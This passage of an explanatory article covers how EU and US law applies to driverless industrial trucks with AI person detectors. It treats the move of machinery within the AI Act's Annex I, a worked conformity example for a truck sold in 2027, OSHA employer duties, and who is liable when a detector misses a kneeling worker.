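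The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects the second condition. If a frozen, built-in detector doesn't need a notified body, it may not be high-risk either. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns against assuming this for every product that makers assess themselves, because the test in the draft guidelines is whether a product is under "enhanced regulatory scrutiny". A separately sold person detector could be high-risk under that test even if harmonised standards eventually allow the supplier to assess it without a notified body.

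The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including the classification rule and a new article on real-world testing. The Act's requirements for data, documentation and human oversight do not apply directly.

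The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers that a law gives it. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, training data and technical documentation
- record-keeping, information for users and human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management, storage of logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

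These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU has harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, makers may use those listed under the AI Act to show that they meet its requirements for high-risk AI. This option is of little use until the AI Act standards exist, and Regulation 2026/1744 cites their late preparation as a reason for delaying the Act. The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series would not bring the same legal benefit unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

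### Testing the arguments of industry and trade unions

Machinery makers wanted the move because they expected to pay for two overlapping assessments of one machine. The EU partly agreed because, it said, the two laws "might lead to overlaps" and machinery needed simpler rules.

Under the AI Act, makers of Section A products could include the AI requirements in the assessment they already needed, so they did not need two separate certificates. They could also combine their risk and quality management systems. The extra cost came from meeting two sets of requirements and finding a notified body authorised to assess AI. The move should reduce this work, but many of the requirements will return in 2028 through the Machinery Regulation. How much makers save depends on how closely the Commission fits the new rules to existing machinery practice.

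Trade unions objected that moving machinery out of Section A leaves workers' protection uncertain while the Commission writes those rules. The deadline for the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements falls about 18 months after the regulation starts to apply. However, Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so leaving machinery in Section A would not have protected workers any sooner. The year's delay comes from that postponement, which also affects other products.

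Workers keep some protection in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation already requires a driverless truck to detect people or run in an enclosed zone. Machines with self-evolving control systems must also stay within their defined task and movement space and keep data on their safety decisions for a year. These last two requirements don't cover frozen models if such models don't count as self-evolving.

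The unions' concern is stronger if the Commission misses the EU's deadline, or if Parliament or the Council rejects its rules, because the AI Act's requirements would not automatically apply to machinery again.

Workers could also permanently lose a protection in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform them and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. National rules on consulting workers may fill the gap, but unions can't count on the new machinery rules to do so.

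### Example: a truck sold in March 2027

Suppose a maker sells a driverless truck in the EU in March 2027. It has a certified laser scanner and a camera-based detector that stops the truck when someone leans into its path above the scan plane. The maker trained the detector, froze it and built it into the truck.

1. The Machinery Regulation applies because this truck goes on the market after 20 January 2027. It doesn't matter if the maker sold identical trucks under the old Directive in 2026.
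2. The maker assesses the risks, including those from any software updates it already plans. It then tests the truck against the requirements for detection, braking, steering and supervision.
3. The maker decides whether the detector is self-evolving. If so, a notified body must assess the detector. If not, the maker can assess the whole truck itself.
4. The maker completes the technical file, signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.
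5. The maker does not need a separate AI Act assessment. If the detector is high-risk, trucks of the same model that it sells after the new AI requirements start to apply will have to meet them.

At step 3, using a notified body is the safer choice. If the maker assesses the detector alone and an authority later adopts the broad reading, every truck the maker has sold will lack a required assessment. The authority could then restrict sales or order a recall. An outside assessor may also find conditions in which the detector misses people, which is useful even if the law does not require the assessment.

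If the maker sells the truck as partly completed machinery, as MiR does with the MiR1200, the integrator that completes it must assess the final machine.

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine after it is sold must carry out a new conformity assessment and take on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the original maker did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. A site that retrained the detector on its own footage might detect more of its workers, but it could also become legally responsible for the result. Before the sale, the site should ask the maker to plan for local retraining.

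### What US employers must do

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts the main duty on employers. OSHA does not certify driverless trucks before sale, so an American buyer can't rely on a federal equivalent of the CE mark.

As of late 2026, OSHA appears to have no standard written specifically for mobile robots. Its Technical Manual has a chapter on industrial robot systems, but this is guidance and deals mostly with robot arms. Several general rules still apply to the hazards these trucks create:

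- The rule on powered industrial trucks, 29 CFR 1910.178, prohibits letting anyone stand or pass under a truck's raised parts. It also requires the manufacturer's written approval for changes that affect safe operation.
- The lockout rule, 1910.147, requires employers to control hazardous energy during servicing.
- The materials handling rule, 1910.176, requires safe clearances in aisles and doorways where mechanical equipment runs.

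OSHA wrote the truck rule for vehicles with drivers, so parts of it, such as operator training, are hard to apply to a driverless truck. In 2022 OSHA proposed updating the rule's design requirements, which refer to a standard from 1969. Employers should check the current text and the rules of any state that runs its own safety programme.

Where no specific rule covers a hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause. This requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that:

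- the employer exposed its workers to a hazard
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard
- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm
- a feasible measure would have removed or substantially reduced it.

Although voluntary standards are not law, OSHA can cite ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 or ANSI/A3 R15.08 as evidence that the industry knows about a hazard and has a practical way to control it. Part 3 of R15.08, which covers users' duties, makes it harder for an employer to argue that only the manufacturer was expected to act. Following a standard helps an employer's defence, but it may not be enough if the employer knows of a danger the standard doesn't cover.

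If a manual states that a detector often misses kneeling people, and a site lets mechanics kneel on an active route, the manual is evidence that the employer knew of the hazard, and closing the route is a feasible remedy. The site's own records of missed detections could also show that the employer knew. Choosing not to keep such records would be a poor defence, because OSHA can also rely on what the industry knows. The site would also lose its best chance of preventing the injury.

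OSHA's fines are modest for a large company, and a lawsuit against the maker can cost far more. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

### Who is answerable after an injury

More than one party can be responsible for the same accident. The table gives the usual position, though national and state laws differ.

| Party | European Union | United States |
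|---|---|---|
| Maker | Must meet the Machinery Regulation and compensate people injured by a defect | May be liable under state law for a defective design, a manufacturing fault or poor warnings |
| Integrator | Has the maker's duties if it completes or substantially modifies the machine | May be liable for its own design or careless installation |
| Employer | Must assess and control risks under national workplace law | Must follow OSHA's rules and usually pays through workers' compensation insurance |

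In the United States, workers' compensation pays without proof that the employer was at fault. In return, the employee usually can't sue the employer, with exceptions such as deliberate harm in many states. The employee can still sue the maker or the integrator. Similarly, statutory accident insurance in Germany normally replaces a claim against the employer unless the employer caused the injury intentionally.

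The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would cover the truck in the example. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The maker can also be liable for a defect that its own later update introduces.

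Suppose a truck hits a kneeling mechanic whom its detector missed. If the maker knew about this weakness and didn't disclose it, the mechanic has a strong claim against it. If the maker clearly warned that the detector wasn't designed to detect kneeling people and the employer ignored the warning, the employer is more likely to have broken workplace law. But a warning may not protect the maker, because kneeling beside machinery is foreseeable and a court may decide that a safer design was practical. An integrator that mounted the camera too high may share the liability.

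To decide between these explanations, investigators need the software version, the camera's position and the sensor data from the moment of the accident. AUVA's recommended minimum for keeping such data is only seven days, so after an injury the site should suspend automatic deletion and save copies before anyone updates or repairs the truck.
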